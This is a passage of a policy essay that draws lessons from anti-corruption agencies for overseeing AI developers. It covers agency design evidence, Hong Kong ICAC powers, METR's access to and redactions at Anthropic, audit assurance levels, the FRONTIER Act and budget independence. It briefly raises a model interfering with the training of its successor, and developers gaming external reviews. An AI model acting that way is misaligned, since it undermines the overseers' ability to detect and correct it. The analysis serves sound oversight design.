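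Schulz's study, a prizewinning master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, tried to deal with the problem of timing. It covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2012 and uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of an agency = (change in countries that created one) − (change in countries that did not)

Schulz compared 118 countries that created an agency after 1996 with 55 that had none. If corruption fell equally in both groups, he would find no effect from the agencies. He left out 25 countries with older agencies, including Singapore, because the World Bank index he used does not go back far enough. The average effect was 0.016 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

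Schulz expected agencies to work only where power is concentrated. A secure ruling group profits from economic growth and wants to stop its officials from obstructing it with demands for bribes, while leaders who face strong rivals often need corrupt payments to hold their supporters together. Nobody has a direct measure of this for 172 countries, so he used growth as a stand-in and separated developing countries that had grown faster than the average rich country from those that had grown more slowly. In his main model, the estimated effect for the fast-growing group is the sum of two numbers:

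−0.063 (rich countries) + 0.104 (the difference between fast-growing developing countries and rich ones) = 0.041

Schulz reads this as a small but significant improvement. However, his significance test applies to the 0.104, so it shows only that fast-growing developing countries did better than rich ones, not that 0.041 differs from zero. His own checks also suggested that the figure for rich countries was biased. Missing data reduced the main model to 127 countries, and businesspeople may rate a country as cleaner simply because its economy is growing. Schulz calls the findings "far from robust". His theory is still useful because it offers a reason why some leaders support an agency and others deny it resources, whereas most writers just say that success requires "political will".

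Peer-reviewed research has found clearer patterns for prosecutors than for anti-corruption agencies. Anne van Aaken and colleagues studied 78 countries and found lower perceived corruption where prosecutors were independent of the government in practice. They suggest that prosecutors who fear reprisals bring fewer cases against members of the government, which gives those members less reason to behave honestly. Causation could also run the other way, since honest governments have less reason to interfere with prosecutors. Using American court data from 1977 to 2003, James Alt and David Lassen found more corruption convictions where prosecutors had greater resources, and signs that the convictions deterred other officials. Jenkins and colleagues see possible lessons for anti-corruption agencies in both studies. This seems reasonable, although an agency that must hand its cases to someone else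 to prosecute may not have the same effect.

The closest peer-reviewed equivalent for agencies themselves is the index in Gemperle (2018), *Comparing anti-corruption agencies*, which covers 53 states between 2006 and 2011. It scores each agency's mandate, political independence, resources and powers, and accountability. A brief analysis of the index suggested that more capable agencies made a government look more serious about reducing corruption, but it gave less support to the idea that an agency can be the decisive institution by itself.

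Recent research has not filled the gap. U4's *What works in anti-corruption* reviewed 55 studies of anti-corruption measures published between 2021 and 2025. Only four dealt with the quality or independence of institutions, and none was a cross-country test of anti-corruption agencies.

The same review found much firmer evidence on audits, because researchers could run experiments:

- Mayors who learned that they had a high chance of being audited accumulated 46% less wealth than mayors with a lower chance.
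- Randomised audits in Brazil roughly halved the handouts that politicians gave voters in an election year.
- In Colombia, informal audits of 208 schools, together with monitoring by parents, made suppliers less likely to skimp on the school meals they had promised.

These results are limited because the mayors reported their own wealth and may have hidden some of it, and because campaign handouts are not always corrupt. But random assignment removes most of the doubt about cause and effect found in the cross-country studies. Audits also resemble the work of outside assessors at AI companies more than criminal investigations do. The experiments suggest that a real chance of inspection can change behaviour. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether it also matters who picks and pays the inspector.

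### Grading agencies against the Jakarta Principles

U4 designed its grading scheme so that it would be possible to test whether following the Jakarta Principles improves results, which has not yet been done. The scheme grew out of an older checklist of more than 80 yes-or-no questions, which could not distinguish powers an agency has on paper from those it uses. The new questions cover five themes: the institution, its leadership, its staff, its money and the oversight of its work. Each of the 16 principles is worth up to 3.125 points, however many questions it has, for a maximum total of 50.

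Two of the questions cover dismissal. On the first, an agency scores a full point if removing its head requires a legal procedure involving at least two branches of the state, half a point if the procedure involves only one, and nothing if no procedure exists. The second covers whether someone outside the executive must approve the grounds for removal, and whether the head can answer the charges in public.

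Deciding how much money is enough is harder. One threshold in the scheme, a budget of US$1 per inhabitant, comes from a 2012 study of 20 agencies, which found that countries whose agencies had such a budget tended to rank better in corruption indices. Hong Kong's ICAC, at about US$24 per resident, is far above this threshold. But the study didn't account for differences in prices or in the jobs that agencies do. Rich countries can also afford larger agencies, and they tend to rank better anyway. The other threshold, 0.2% of the national budget, at least adjusts for what a country can afford.

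Weighting every principle equally is questionable, because an agency whose head the president could dismiss at will might lose only the 3.125 points for that principle and still score almost 94%. U4's researchers think scores on individual questions will be more informative than the totals, and they recommend following agencies whose compliance changes over time. That would be a better test than ranking countries, because much else about a country stays the same when it changes one rule.

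Collecting the data will take work, because when the researchers tried the scheme on three agencies in late 2024, they could answer only about half of the questions from public sources. Transparency International's *ACA Assessment Tool* describes a similar scheme with 50 indicators. Transparency International had used it on eight Asian agencies by 2017, far too few to show which of the 50 features matter.

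### Guard dogs and watchdogs

Gabriel Kuris, a researcher who has written case studies of agencies on several continents, doubts that extensive powers to investigate, arrest and prosecute decide whether an agency succeeds. Campaigners usually want agencies to have more power. Transparency International's *How to make anti-corruption agencies accountable and independent*, for example, recommends these powers. Jenkins and colleagues explain that Kuris divides agencies into "guard dogs", which can investigate crimes and sometimes prosecute them, and "watchdogs", which identify corruption and concentrate on prevention. Guard dogs can typically arrest suspects, search premises and freeze assets, while watchdogs may be able to demand documents and hold hearings but can then only report what they find.

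Kuris accepts that guard dogs can achieve a lot, with Hong Kong and Singapore as the usual examples. But their powers have drawbacks. Guard dogs need large, expensive staffs. They have to prove to a high standard that a particular person committed a crime, so they tend to pursue simple cases rather than address badly designed systems. The law often stops them from commenting on a case for years, while the suspect attacks the case on television. Powerful people also feel threatened by them and retaliate.

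Slovenia's Commission for the Prevention of Corruption had about 30 staff and no police powers, but it could demand documents and speak freely about its findings. After the 2008 financial crisis, its reports on leading politicians helped set off nationwide protests that brought down the government. Such an agency depends on other people to react, so the same reports might have achieved nothing in a country with a tame press or frightened voters.

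Jon Quah, who studied 42 agencies in the Asia-Pacific region, found instead that agencies with strong enforcement mandates tended to be much more effective than watchdogs. Quah and Kuris both compared cases, and both comparisons could mislead. Governments that grant strong powers may be the ones that want their agency to succeed, which would make the powers look more useful than they are. Kuris's most detailed evidence comes from eight agencies that had all operated for at least a decade and still existed when he finished, so it leaves out agencies that governments had already destroyed. The evidence suggests that strong powers help when courts are honest and politicians are supportive, and add little otherwise.

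The auditors that AI developers are now hiring under the White House accord are rather weak watchdogs. They cannot arrest or fine anyone, and unlike the Slovenian commission, they cannot demand documents. If Kuris is right, their lack of power to punish may matter less than their inability to obtain information and publish it.

### What insiders think of Australia's commissions

Australia has an anti-corruption commission in each of its nine jurisdictions (the federal government, six states and two territories), so it is a good place to compare designs. Ng (2026) interviewed 58 people for *Anti-Corruption Commissions*, including 23 current or former commissioners and deputies, six former state premiers and four inspectors who oversee commissions. Almost all thought the commissions had been beneficial. They were less sure that the commissions had changed politicians than that they had changed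 civil servants.

This is informed opinion, not a measured effect. The largest group of interviewees had run the bodies they were judging, and some participants joined on the recommendation of others. Ng's evidence is more useful for understanding why the commissions' own performance measures mislead. One deputy commissioner had a target of 100 "engagements" a year, and a talk to three people counted the same as one to a thousand. Another objected to targets such as clearing 80% of referrals within 90 days, because they reward speed over fairness. Tim Read, a Victorian politician, pointed to a long investigation into a local council near Melbourne that would fail any measure of timeliness but that he thought had probably been a success.

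The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of an agency's effectiveness. In New South Wales, people must answer the commission's questions, but prosecutors generally cannot use those answers against them in court. A hearing can therefore expose serious misconduct without leading to a conviction.

Ng also lists specific changes that followed investigations. The New South Wales government agreed to create a scheme for barring companies and people from public contracts after the commission exposed corrupt contracting at a council and the state transport department. The Northern Territory began requiring checks on job applicants' qualifications after its commission reported that an official had invented her qualifications. Such changes are easier to verify than a general claim of deterrence, though they do not prove that corruption fell. An AI auditor could similarly be judged by whether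 a developer changed its testing or security after a critical finding.

Several interviewees thought people mattered more than laws. One inspector said that legislation was rarely the problem and that bad appointments produced bad results. A former commissioner complained that governments like to appoint retired judges and leading barristers, who know how to question a witness but not how to run an organisation, and that this causes long delays. If they are right, studies that compare only agencies' legal designs will miss one of the main causes of success.

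### Independence in Singapore and in Africa

Nearly every list of desirable features includes independence, but two sets of cases seem to contradict the view that agencies need it to be effective. Singapore's Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau, which de Sousa dates to October 1952, reports to the prime minister. This is a serious weakness by the standards of the Jakarta Principles, yet the bureau is among the most admired anti-corruption agencies in the world. Singapore ranked third in the 2020 Corruption Perceptions Index, ahead of Hong Kong in 11th place.

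Schulz's theory offers a plausible explanation. Singapore's leaders were secure in power and wanted to stop civil servants from taking bribes that would hold back the economy, so they had good reason to support the bureau. The bureau did not need protection from these leaders to investigate their subordinates. The arrangement is much less reassuring if the suspect is the prime minister. The constitution partly addresses this by letting the bureau's director investigate with the president's agreement if the prime minister refuses consent. Singapore is also small, rich and orderly, and Quah himself warns that its approach might suit only similar places.

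A developer's internal safety team is in much the same position as the bureau. It can be very effective at catching engineers who skip a required test if the chief executive wants them caught, but it is a poor check on the chief executive's decision to release a model early.

Research on Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania appears to go further and treat independence as harmful. Governments there gave their new agencies as few links as possible to the police and the justice ministry, because donors feared that inefficient or corrupt departments would weaken them. The agencies paid better salaries and recruited university graduates, which kept out most police officers and left the agencies short of forensic experience. According to GI ACE, a research programme on corruption, this independence was "a major impediment". The agencies and the police investigated the same matters separately, sometimes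 as rivals, and the lack of coordination often weakened the evidence that reached court.

These agencies, however, were isolated from their colleagues and exposed to political pressure. Presidents could appoint and dismiss the directors, and in Malawi very few served a full term. Many of those dismissed early had angered the president or were removed when a new one took office. The researchers recommend joint task forces with the police and stronger protection from the presidency. Their findings suggest that agencies should be independent of the people they may have to investigate but still work closely with other investigators.

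*Fighting Corruption While Having Hands Tied*, a study of Thailand's Public Sector Anti-Corruption Commission based on 41 interviews, concludes that strong legal independence is the best way to protect an agency's actual independence in a highly politicised country. The study covers only one agency, but it offers some evidence that formal rules are worth having even though politicians can ignore them.

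AI oversight could easily repeat the mistake made with African anti-corruption agencies. An auditor hired under the accord, a non-profit evaluator such as METR and a government institute might each examine the same model but see different parts of the evidence. If confidentiality agreements stop them from sharing what they find, none of them may notice that a developer has given them inconsistent accounts.

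### How good the evidence is for each feature

Measured effects support only a few features, and most of this evidence comes from research on audits and prosecutors. The evidence for public support is weaker than for those features but stronger than for the rest. *Differential public support and the independence of anticorruption agencies* measured its link with the ICAC's activity, but in one city and with few observations.

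| Feature | Type of evidence | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| A real chance of being audited | Measured effect, from experiments | U4 |
| More resources for prosecutors | Measured association, within the United States | Jenkins and colleagues |
| Prosecutors' actual independence | Measured association, across 78 countries | Jenkins and colleagues |
| Strong enforcement powers | Case comparison, with conflicting conclusions | Jenkins and colleagues |
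| Cooperation with police and prosecutors | Case comparison | GI ACE |
| Protecting the head from dismissal | Case comparison and expert consensus | GI ACE; U4 |
| A single fixed term and cross-party appointment | Expert consensus | Ng |
| A basis in the constitution | Expert consensus | U4 |
| Outside oversight of the agency | Expert consensus | Ng; Transparency International |

Many experts learned from the same few successes, above all Hong Kong and Singapore, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Current and former agency heads also helped write the Jakarta Principles, and they had a personal interest in secure tenure, good pay and legal immunity.

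A feature can still be important if no study has measured its effect. Researchers can randomly choose which mayors to audit, but no president will agree to let chance decide whether he can dismiss the person investigating him. For protections like this, we have to rely on individual cases and on reasoning about incentives.

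## Powers to obtain information

Slovenia's anti-corruption commission had a legal right to demand documents, and it helped bring down a government without arresting anyone. Hong Kong's ICAC can obtain much more than documents, and the law specifies which steps need a court's approval. Most overseers of AI developers have no such rights and see only what the developer agrees to show them.

### How the ICAC investigates

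If a restaurant owner complains that an official is selling licences, the ICAC can start investigating at once, because the law requires the commissioner to investigate such complaints and only the Chief Executive can give the commissioner orders. More than 90% of the agency's investigations begin with a report from the public, according to *Anti-Corruption Measures of the Independent Commission Against Corruption*, a paper by Wong, an ICAC assistant director.

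The investigators would probably look at the official's money first. The commissioner can authorise them to inspect bank accounts and company records without going to court, if there is reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed an offence and that the records are relevant. They can also examine the accounts of the official's relatives and associates, because a careful person would hide a bribe there. The official may not know about the inspection, because anyone who tips off a suspect without a good excuse commits an offence.

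If an official's accounts contain more money than a government salary could account for, the ICAC can ask a court for permission to demand an explanation. The official must then list assets and spending in a sworn declaration, and the ICAC can require other people to supply what they know. Such a demand alerts the suspect, and Godber fled during the week he was given to respond. The ICAC can now also ask the courts to order suspects to surrender their travel documents and to freeze their assets.

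These powers come from two laws, the Independent Commission Against Corruption Ordinance (ICACO) and the Prevention of Bribery Ordinance (POBO).

| Step | Legal basis | Does a court have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | ICACO, section 12 | No |
| Inspect bank accounts and company records | POBO, section 13 | No, the commissioner authorises it |
| Make a suspect declare assets, or others supply information | POBO, section 14 | Yes |
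| Freeze assets | POBO, section 14C | Yes |
| Take travel documents | POBO, section 17A | Yes |
| Search premises | POBO, section 17 | Normally, by issuing a warrant |
| Arrest a suspect | ICACO, section 10 | No, but a magistrate must see a detained suspect within 48 hours |

Using these powers on a large case takes a lot of work. In 1982 the ICAC began investigating bribes that had allowed substandard cement into 26 public housing blocks. Wong reports that its investigators made enquiries of 3,730 people and companies and travelled as far as Cyprus and New Zealand.

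Section 10 of the POBO allows prosecution when investigators find an official's unexplained wealth but cannot prove a specific bribe. Current or former officials commit an offence if they live above what their official pay could support, or control assets out of proportion to that pay, without a satisfactory explanation. Prosecutors must first prove what the official earned and owned, and that the gap between them is too large to have come from the salary. The official then has to explain the gap to the court, and faces up to ten years in prison if the explanation fails.

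Shifting the burden in this way conflicts with the usual presumption of innocence, and the UN Convention only asks countries to consider creating such an offence. Hong Kong's Court of Appeal upheld section 10 in 1995, in *Attorney General v Hui Kin-hong*, partly because officials are well placed to explain their own wealth. Chung explains in *Independence and Integrity of Judges, Prosecutors and Anti-Corruption Officials* that the Secretary for Justice must also consent to the prosecution.

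A similar rule could work well for safety commitments. If a developer promised to run a test and could not produce the records, an auditor would treat the test as not run. This seems fairer than section 10, because the developer chose to make the promise, controls the records and does not risk prison.

### When an overseer can only ask

The British prime minister's independent adviser on ministers' conduct has no legal right to obtain documents, and in 2021 could open an inquiry only with the prime minister's agreement. That year the adviser, Lord Geidt, examined who had paid to refurbish Prime Minister Boris Johnson's flat in Downing Street. In May he concluded that Johnson had not broken the ministerial code.

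Meanwhile, the Electoral Commission, which can require people to hand over documents, was investigating whether the Conservative Party had properly declared the same money. Its report in December described a WhatsApp message in which Johnson had asked the donor to authorise more work on the flat. Geidt had not seen this message. Johnson apologised and explained that he had changed his phone. Geidt stood by his conclusion but criticised the failure to give him the message.

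Whether or not Johnson hid the message deliberately, Geidt had no way to tell whether an answer was complete. He found out that this one wasn't only because a body with stronger powers happened to be looking at the same events.

### Access that developers grant

Like Geidt, most AI evaluators depend on those they examine for information. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes something the company dislikes may not be given access again.

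A September evaluation by METR (2026) shows what this kind of access can involve. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR assessed how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run its own tests over the internet for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, so readers can judge how much weight to give the result, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

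Some reviews have covered more than a single release. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot review of whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

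METR has also used non-public material to criticise a developer's case. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and questions too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. An auditor who reported only whether the conclusion was right would have left out that the company had reached it on poor evidence.

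### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's largest review of this kind examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help it build better models, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company has suitable safeguards. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

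The data went well beyond what evaluators usually see. A list from METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's performance.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a continuing arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access", intended to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

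METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one measure of ability. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

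Because this range is so wide, readers would want to know what else persuaded METR, but they can see little of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

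This reason is plausible, because evidence about what makes research faster could help competitors speed up, and a faster race would increase the danger METR was trying to assess. But a company could use the same right to hide evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers would struggle to tell the difference. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

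METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows the benefit of private access more clearly. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers could not have known how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

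Anthropic may have shown METR more than any current law would have forced it to show. Voluntary access can encourage employees to speak openly, which a legal demand might not. But the company can end the arrangement, and other developers don't have to offer similar access. Voluntary access also works best when the company is honest. After a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

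### Levels of assurance

Reviews based on such different levels of access need labels so that readers know how far to trust them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation.

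- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would give more confidence than AAL-2, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
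- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

To reach the higher levels, auditors would need access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff. How much access they needed would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of confidence they sought. METR had some of the access expected at AAL-2 for its autumn assessment, but it examined one question rather than the company's safety and security as a whole.

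Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, that evaluate AI models and would gain if audits became standard. But the scale makes weak audits look worse, which is not obviously in auditors' commercial interest. The scale would also help with the White House accord, which requires an external assessment without specifying how deep it must go. Two companies could therefore both announce they had passed an audit, even if one auditor had read a few policy documents and the other had spent months with internal data.

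### Legal rights of access

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would legally require a large developer to give its annual auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs. A very large developer would have to give much the same access to its IVO, the licensed assessor. The developer could impose only reasonable and narrowly tailored security rules on the IVO. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see, so a company that withheld records could not easily claim that the report had cleared it.

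The bill also addresses the redaction problem METR faced. An IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a copy, and would have to describe and justify anything it removed. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have another 30 days to review it, reading the full report in private if necessary. Under such a rule, Anthropic might still have withheld METR's evidence from the public, but an official with no stake in the company would have decided whether it was entitled to do so.

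Under the bill, a developer that refused to give an IVO access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill also requires the developer to show federal officials the unredacted report, but the penalty does not cover this duty, so the Attorney General would have to seek a court order. The rules for annual compliance audits are inconsistent. One provision gives officials access only to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts.

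The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models (Article 91) and to evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider may have to give access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the provider refuses or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

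Like the ICAC's powers, these let investigators start with records and take more intrusive steps if the records are not enough. They also don't depend on an auditor hired by the company. But they took effect only on 2 August 2026, and four months of practice at most is too little to show whether the Commission will use them against a developer that resists.

The US Congress can already compel disclosure by subpoena. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal that Congress use this power to obtain METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the speed of its research. A subpoena could settle a particular dispute about evidence, but Congress would need enough political interest to issue one, and the committee would need technical help to understand what it received.

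### Continuous supervision

A legal right to information is less useful if the overseer exercises it only once a year. Developers use their most capable models internally before release, and some of the most serious risks could arise during that period. If someone stole a model, or the model interfered with the training of its successor, an annual audit could miss it.

Bank regulators deal with a similar problem through continuous supervision. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors regularly meet bank staff. Supervisors can demand almost any document, question employees and decide for themselves what to examine more closely. The routine reports help them notice changes, which they can then investigate in depth.

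Continuous supervision works best with staff who specialise in one company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams like these learn how a company makes decisions and whom to ask when a report looks odd. They do not always need to work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at power plants, but British bank supervisors tend to work from their own offices. A team of the Federal Reserve's size for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would require 90 to 120 people in total. A government could manage that number, although hiring them away from AI companies would be hard.

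For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with automated checks. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, and carry out extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated checks would cover things that change quickly, such as how a deployed model behaves. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when they stopped being true. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach. An IVO would assess the developer continuously and report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

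METR's team at Anthropic already has some advantages of dedicated supervisors, because its members can learn from the inside how the company works. But it has no legal right to documents that Anthropic wants to withhold.

Continuous supervision also has problems. The company still prepares most of the information, and employees can avoid leaving a record by talking in person. Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its point of view. They may also fail to act on what they find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they did find. Annual audits share most of these problems, though, and give the overseer fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

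### Trade secrets and security

Developers can reasonably object that every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. A competitor could save months by learning how a leading company trains its models, and a criminal could misuse the details of a safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A small non-profit would struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

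One remedy is to keep the material on the company's premises. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require annual auditors to read records on site, and let developers restrict note-taking and copying. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although auditors would need a way to check its work. METR already limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

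When auditors read records on site, the company can see which ones interest them. Hong Kong's investigators can read a suspect's bank records without the suspect knowing, but an auditor using an AI developer's computer has no such privacy. The developer could at least agree not to monitor which records auditors open, except to investigate a suspected leak.

Some findings could be dangerous to disclose, such as a new way to get a model to help with a biological weapon. Nguyen and colleagues propose handling these with a small group with security clearances and three tiers of disclosure. The public would receive unclassified ratings, the company would receive confidential findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. They want these tiers in place from the first day because officials tend to stretch undefined national security restrictions. Without defined tiers, a government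 could classify a finding because it embarrassed a favoured company.

These remedies suggest that secrecy is a better reason to limit what overseers may copy and publish than to limit what they may see. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. A developer that shows its records to a potential buyer under strict terms should be able to show them to a safety auditor under similar terms.

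## Who chooses the watchdog and who pays for it

Full access to records does not help much if the overseer depends on the people it oversees for its funding or appointment. Anti-corruption agencies have tried several ways to reduce that dependence.

### How budgets discipline an agency

Most agencies have to ask the government for money every year. A government that dislikes an investigation can therefore hinder it without ordering anyone to stop, by approving less than the agency asked for and describing the difference as a saving. The agency will probably have to leave posts empty, and it will be tempted to postpone long investigations of powerful people because they take so many staff. Nobody can easily prove that the government intended this. A commissioner who fears a cut may also avoid a sensitive case, so the power to cut the budget can protect a government even if it never uses that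 power.

A government can also give an agency more work without more money. Stephen O'Bryan, a former head of Victoria's anti-corruption commission, told Ng that towards the end of his term there was talk of making the commission investigate certain police matters. He thought the extra work could have left it unable to run major investigations into the rest of the public sector. In Queensland, the integrity commissioner was formally an independent officer of Parliament, but the Public Service Commission controlled the office's staff and finances. The two came into conflict, partly over resources, as requests for the commissioner's advice rose.

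An agency with a small budget has to ask for more money whenever it takes on a large case. Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, had a core budget of about £34 million a year until 2018 and relied on the Treasury for extra money for its biggest investigations. Ministers could in principle have denied funds to one case without cutting the core budget. The government then raised the core budget to about £53 million, so the office had to ask less often.

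### The New South Wales dispute

The New South Wales ICAC spent years in a public dispute over its budget. In 2019 it faced proposed cuts that would have left it A$4 million short of what it needed to maintain its existing work. Ng says the cuts followed the commission's revelation that the premier, Gladys Berejiklian, had a close personal relationship with Daryl Maguire, a former member of parliament under investigation for corruption. But that revelation came in October 2020, so it cannot explain cuts proposed a year earlier. The government may just have wanted to save money. Either way, it controlled the budget of a commission that had to decide whether to investigate its politicians.

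The state's Auditor-General, Margaret Crawford, reported on the problem in the same month as the revelation. The New South Wales Auditor-General's *The effectiveness of the financial arrangements and management practices* (2020) covers the commission and three other watchdogs: the Ombudsman, the Electoral Commission and the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission. Crawford concluded that the funding arrangements threatened their independence, for several reasons:

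- The government was not open about how it made funding decisions.
- It applied general savings measures to the watchdogs, including "efficiency dividends", which are routine yearly cuts.
- Watchdogs that needed extra money had to go through the Department of Premier and Cabinet.
- The same department asked the watchdogs to report to it on their activities and results.

A commission investigating the premier might therefore have had to ask the premier's own department for the money to continue.

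Crawford wanted Parliament to have a larger role, but she also called on the Treasury and the premier's department to introduce a new funding model. Government News' *Alarm bells over proposed new ICAC funding model* reports that Peter Hall, the commission's chief commissioner, agreed with her about the problem but warned that this solution could be unlawful. Her plan would also have let two government departments design the watchdogs' protection from the government. In the New South Wales ICAC's *A parliamentary solution to a funding model for the ICAC*, Hall asked Parliament to create a funding mechanism outside the government's control.

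Parliament changed the law in 2024. Before each budget, the Treasurer must now tell each watchdog in writing how much money the government will propose for it, and explain any difference from the amount the watchdog requested. The parliamentary committee that oversees the watchdog gets a copy and has three months to examine the proposal and report on it. The government can still propose a cut, but the committee can publicly criticise its reasons.

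The early results are encouraging. The New South Wales Parliament's *Appropriation for the services of the ICAC for 2025-2026* records that the commission received all the money it had requested. However, the commission told the committee that its caseload had grown and that it might have to ask the Treasurer for contingency funding. The government therefore still controls extra funding during the year, which the commission could need urgently for an unexpected investigation. The law will face a harder test when the commission is investigating a minister in the government that is preparing its budget.

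David Shoebridge, a Greens politician who campaigned for the change in New South Wales, told Ng that he had tried to get similar protection for Australia's federal commission. Both Labor and the Coalition resisted. The two alternate in government, so each could expect to control the commission's budget at some point.

### Ways to protect a budget

Victoria's watchdogs have proposed three bodies that could set their budgets instead of the government: a parliamentary committee, the presiding officers of Parliament, or an independent commission or tribunal. A committee's members are elected, but it offers little protection if the governing party controls it. Ng recommends that the committees overseeing anti-corruption commissions have an independent chair and a majority from outside the government. A tribunal would be further from party politics, but unelected people would be deciding how to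 spend public money, although the sums are small compared with a state's budget.

Multi-year funding makes it harder to punish an agency quickly. If Parliament approves four years of money at once, a government angered by a case in the first year has to wait or openly reverse that approval. But inflation and large cases can make a fixed sum inadequate, and the agency will be vulnerable again when the funding period ends.

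A statutory floor sets the agency's minimum budget in law, for example as a share of government spending. The threshold in U4's grading scheme is 0.2% of the national budget, which would guarantee an agency $20 million a year in a country that spends $10 billion. A government can still repeal the floor or pay the money late, and it may start to treat the minimum as the normal amount. A floor is probably most useful combined with the New South Wales rule, because the government then has to justify refusing anything above the minimum.

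### Who appoints the head

A secure budget helps less if the government can appoint a friend to run the agency. In Victoria, the attorney-general selects the head of the anti-corruption commission and a parliamentary committee can veto the choice. Tim Read, a member of the state parliament, told Ng that the committee doesn't learn who else applied. It can reject someone who is clearly unsuitable, but it can't tell whether the government passed over a better candidate.

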